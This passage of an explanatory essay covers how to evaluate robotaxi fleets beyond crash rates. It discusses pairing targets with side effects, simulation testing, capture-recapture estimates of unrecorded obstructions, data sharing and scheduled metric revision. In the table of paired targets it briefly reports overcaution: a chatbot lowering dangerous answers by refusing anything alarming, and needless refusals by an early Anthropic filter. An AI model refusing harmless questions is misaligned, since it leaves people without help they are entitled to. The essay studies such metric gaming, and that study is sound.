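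Scanlon and colleagues have a good reason for the narrow scope. They prefer outcomes that researchers can measure directly, and an airbag deployment is much easier to define than an obstruction. Seven of the fifteen authors worked for companies developing automated vehicles, and two were IIHS researchers who later helped conduct the institute's study of Waymo. Agreement among such a group is valuable because a company will find it harder to reject a method that its own staff helped write. But if that one item were required, researchers would only have to add a paragraph, and readers would learn what the crash rate leaves out.

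### How a system could score perfectly and do harm

Once evaluators have drafted a set of metrics, they can imagine a system that scores perfectly on all of them and ask how it could still hurt someone. They need only the list of metrics and a group of people with different interests. Each person describes an unwelcome way a system could achieve that score, and the group discards the scenarios that could not happen.

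A robotaxi fleet judged only on crashes would do very well if its cars stopped whenever they were unsure and waited for help, but a stopped car could block an ambulance. A fleet could also achieve a perfect score by refusing trips to difficult streets, leaving the people who live there without service. If evaluators add metrics for both problems, they can ask again how a fleet could score well and still cause harm.

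This exercise takes little effort, but it produces far more possible harms than anyone can measure, and the participants may all overlook the same ones. A break-even analysis can help them choose which possible harms to pursue.

Testers can check some of these possibilities in simulation before any passenger gets into a car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent testers put a company's driving software into simulated traffic without needing to know how it works. They would consider collisions that the vehicle provokes, such as when it brakes hard and the car behind hits it, as well as those it fails to avoid.

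Dangerous events are rare, so ordinary simulated traffic would consist mostly of uneventful driving. Liu and colleagues make the dangerous events more common and then correct for this, a method called importance sampling. If a manoeuvre by another driver normally occurs once in 100,000 trips and the simulation makes it occur once in 100, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

They still count only crashes, so their test would not detect a blocked ambulance. Testers could add ambulances to the simulated traffic and record their delays with and without robotaxis. The results would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers moved aside, which someone would have to check against drivers on real streets.

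### Splitting the results and pairing the targets

Once a system is in service, an evaluator can start by breaking down existing results by who was harmed. This requires knowing where each event happened and something about the people involved, and it produces a separate rate for each group. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 San Francisco incidents, or 15 percent, happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The citywide total would have been the same if the incidents had been spread evenly.

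The Tenderloin is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews, so an evaluator would have to compare the number of incidents with the number of emergency calls to find out whether robotaxis interfere more often there. Even if the rate per call is ordinary, people in the district still experience more delays.

Harms to small groups are hard to detect. Suppose a group would suffer four injuries a year with human drivers and robotaxis double its risk. At the usual 5 percent significance level, an evaluator would need to see at least nine injuries in a year to conclude that the risk had risen, and the chance of seeing that many is only about 41 percent. If the evaluator examines many groups, some will appear worse off by luck. Choosing the groups in advance reduces this problem, and collecting data for several years provides more cases.

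An evaluator can also pair each target with an outcome that people might worsen to meet it. To find that outcome, the evaluator can ask what the easiest way to meet the target would be and what it would damage.

| Target | Cheap way to improve it | Paired outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer robotaxi crashes | Stop the car whenever the software is unsure | Minutes that cars spend blocking traffic or emergency vehicles |
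| More emergencies caught by automatic braking | Brake on weaker evidence | False activations per hour of driving |
| Fewer children hit near a school | Discourage children from walking | Number of children who walk |
| Fewer dangerous answers from a chatbot | Refuse anything that sounds alarming | Harmless questions refused |

Pairing revealed the extra rear-end crashes in the federal study of red-light cameras and the needless refusals by Anthropic's early filter. In both cases, the researchers already had a good idea of what the side effect would be.

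The two results are most useful when the evaluator reports them separately and sets a limit for the paired outcome in advance. In a single score, a large gain in the target can hide a loss in the other outcome. In a related proposal, Koopman and Widen define safety as meeting a set of constraints instead of minimising total risk. But two metrics still leave out other outcomes, so a manager who meets both targets could be making something else worse.

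### Records the operator does not control

A company has little reason to look for harm that its metrics leave out, and it may not be able to see that harm. A robotaxi stopped in an ambulance's path may record the siren and flashing lights, but not what happened to the patient. Public services keep records that can fill some of these gaps.

| Record | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
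| Fire-service log | Blocked fire engines and the work of moving a stopped car | Incidents that crews had no time to write up |
| Ambulance location data | Where an ambulance stopped and for how long | What it was waiting for |
| Emergency calls | Stranded cars and trapped passengers | Problems that nobody phoned about |
| Hospital records | How ill patients were and whether they recovered | Whether anything delayed the ambulance |

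None of these records shows the whole chain from a stopped car to a worse outcome for a patient, so an evaluator has to link them by time and place. For example, the evaluator could find every time an ambulance on an urgent call stopped for more than 30 seconds, check whether a robotaxi was within 50 metres, and ask the hospital what happened to the patient. Because patients' records are private, a health agency might do the linking and publish only the totals.

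Searching independent records has produced better evidence of overlooked harm than the other methods have. In San Francisco, hospital data included critical injuries missing from police data, and fire department reports described obstructions that crash data could not show. According to Koopman and Widen, none of the obstructions definitively harmed anyone, so the reports are evidence of a risk rather than of injuries.

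Independent records have their own biases. Firefighters who dislike robotaxis may report them more readily than they would a badly parked van. When a department starts asking crews for reports, the number of reports will rise even if nothing changes on the streets. Automatic location data are less prone to both problems, so they are worth using alongside written logs.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

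If two sources record the same kind of event, the overlap between them can help an evaluator estimate how many events both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that robotaxis obstruct emergency vehicles N times in a year. The operator records n₁ of these events, the fire service records n₂, and m appear in both sets of records. If the fire service is just as likely to record an event whether or not the operator did, its share of the operator's events should be about the same as its share of all events:

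m / n₁ = n₂ / N

Rearranging gives

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

With 60 operator records, 50 fire-service records and 20 events in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 20 = 150 events. The two sources together contain 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different events, so about 60 are in neither. The operator has recorded 40 percent of that total and the fire service a third.

The overlap is small, so chance has a large effect on the result. Even if every assumption holds, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 110 to 185 events. Matching errors also affect the estimate, which would rise from 150 to 200 if wrong times or street names hid five of the 20 matches.

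The assumption of independence often fails, because a serious incident is more likely to appear in both records. Suppose there were actually 150 events, 50 long obstructions and 100 short ones. The operator records 80 percent of the long ones and the fire service records 60 percent, while each records 20 percent of the short ones.

| | True number | Operator | Fire service | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
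| Long obstructions | 50 | 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 |
| Short obstructions | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
| All together | 150 | 60 | 50 | 28 | 107 |

The sources have the same totals, but they now share 28 events instead of 20. The formula gives 107, which is 43 too few. The two sources missed 68 events, and the estimate accounts for only 25 of them. Estimating the long and short obstructions separately and adding the results gives the right answer, but only if the evaluator knows that longer obstructions are more likely to appear in both records.

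Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If fire crews did not write a report when the operator's staff came to move the car, fewer events would appear in both sets of records. If 10 events appeared in both instead of 20, the estimate would double to 300. A third source, such as emergency calls, lets statisticians test for some kinds of dependence, but not all.

Capture-recapture cannot estimate events that neither source could record. If a dispatcher sends an ambulance the long way round to avoid a street full of stranded robotaxis, the ambulance is delayed, but there is no obstruction to record. The estimate of 150 therefore covers only the kinds of delay that somebody might notice and write down.

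### Why companies keep their records private

An evaluator cannot calculate the overlap without the operator's records. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of autonomous vehicle companies about why firms rarely share data on crashes and near-crashes. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The data are expensive to prepare and can reveal how a company improves its driving software, so sharing them is politically difficult even within a company.

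Twelve interviews are too few to show how common a reason is, though they can uncover reasons that outsiders had not considered. People who agree to be interviewed about sharing data may be more open to it than their colleagues. Still, the findings suggest that better data-sharing software will achieve little unless companies have a reason to use it.

Sandhaus and colleagues suggest separating knowledge that should be public from knowledge that can stay private. Companies could describe dangerous road situations on a shared platform without revealing the models that handle them, or a university could hold the data as an intermediary. Governments could require some sharing and could help pay to prepare the data.

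The trade-secret argument is much weaker for obstructions than for camera recordings. An evaluator needs the time, place and duration of each stop to match its records with a fire-service log. A competitor would learn little about the software from these details, although it might learn where the fleet is busiest. However, Sandhaus and colleagues note that official reports often give only general information, such as the month of a crash, which is not enough to tell whether two records describe the same event.

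Operators must be involved because they often have the best data. Lin and colleagues point out that this conflicts with independence, since a company that supplies the data may also define the events and choose the comparison. They recommend outside audits, controlled access to data and independent replication of studies. A regulator could also ask for the raw times and places of all stops in traffic, so that the company would not decide which ones counted as obstructions.

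### Whether more metrics are worth having

Every additional metric costs money to collect and check, and that money might do more good spent on safer junctions. Evaluators can limit the cost by using existing records or studying a sample. For example, a city could examine every ambulance delay for one month a year and spend more only if it found a problem. STPA and similar methods mostly take staff time, and changing a design before deployment is usually cheaper than changing it afterwards.

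More metrics also give a company more ways to present itself well. If it tracks 20 unrelated measures and nothing has changed, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change by luck, and the company can choose whether to mention it. Choosing the measures in advance and publishing every result prevents this selective reporting. A company can also game the measures, but this is harder if someone else records the paired outcome. For example, a company might improve its crash rate by stopping its cars more often, but it cannot edit the fire service's log of any problems those stops cause.

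A more serious concern is that having many targets makes it harder to hold managers responsible. Everyone can see whether a manager met a single target, but a manager with fifteen can do badly on the most important ones and point to good results on the others. Regulators can reduce this problem by setting a few targets, each with a named person responsible for it, and using the remaining metrics as limits or alarms. A paired outcome that crosses its limit would lead to an investigation, but a good result would not earn a bonus or make up for a missed target.

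These methods depend on somebody imagining a harm or recording a trace of it. STPA cannot include a loss that no stakeholder mentions, and hospital records don't show that a person has stopped going out. No evaluator can prove that a list of harms is complete, but open-ended questions can make it longer. A city could ask residents what they have stopped doing since robotaxis arrived, and have someone read the free-text remarks in complaints and crew reports as well as count the ticked boxes. Someone also needs the time and authority to investigate complaints that fit no existing category.

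The methods are still useful despite this limitation. An evaluator who finds one of three hidden harms has improved the decision, as long as nobody treats the longer list as complete.

### Revising metrics on a schedule

A good set of metrics can get worse with use. People get better at meeting the targets, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that continuing to optimize a fixed, incomplete measure can eventually do net harm. The system and its surroundings also change, so UL 4600 requires companies to track safety performance indicators and use experience from the road to find new risks after deployment.

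If an agency sets a fixed date for revising its metrics, nobody has to prove there is a problem before the agency looks for one. Such proof may be hard to get because the metrics may leave out the evidence of their own failure, and companies that do well on the current measures will resist changing them. A fixed date also gives companies time to prepare. Euro NCAP, for example, approved its 2026 rating scheme in 2023. A schedule might have prompted NHTSA to act sooner on its bunched star ratings.

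At each review, evaluators could ask again how a system might score perfectly and still do harm, drawing on incidents and complaints since the previous review. They could check whether improvements in the target metric still accompany improvements in more serious outcomes, and whether any paired outcome has worsened. They could also drop metrics that have not affected any decision, to free resources for new ones.

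The main drawback of a new definition is that it makes new figures hard to compare with old ones. California has expanded its reporting rules for autonomous vehicles beyond counts of human takeovers, and Lin and colleagues warn that anyone comparing periods must allow for such changes. An agency can reduce this problem by collecting both measures for a year. If the old definition gives 100 events in that year and the new one gives 130, analysts can use that ratio to roughly connect the two series, although it may change over time.

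Reviews can also be too frequent. An agency that expects 20 serious events a year will often see anything from 12 to 29 by chance, so if it changed its metrics every year, it would mostly be reacting to chance. A review every three years would give it about 60 events to examine, and it could still act at once if it learned of something dangerous. A company might also use a review to get rid of a measure that embarrasses it. To guard against this, the agency can publish its reasons for dropping a target and keep collecting the data for a few more years.
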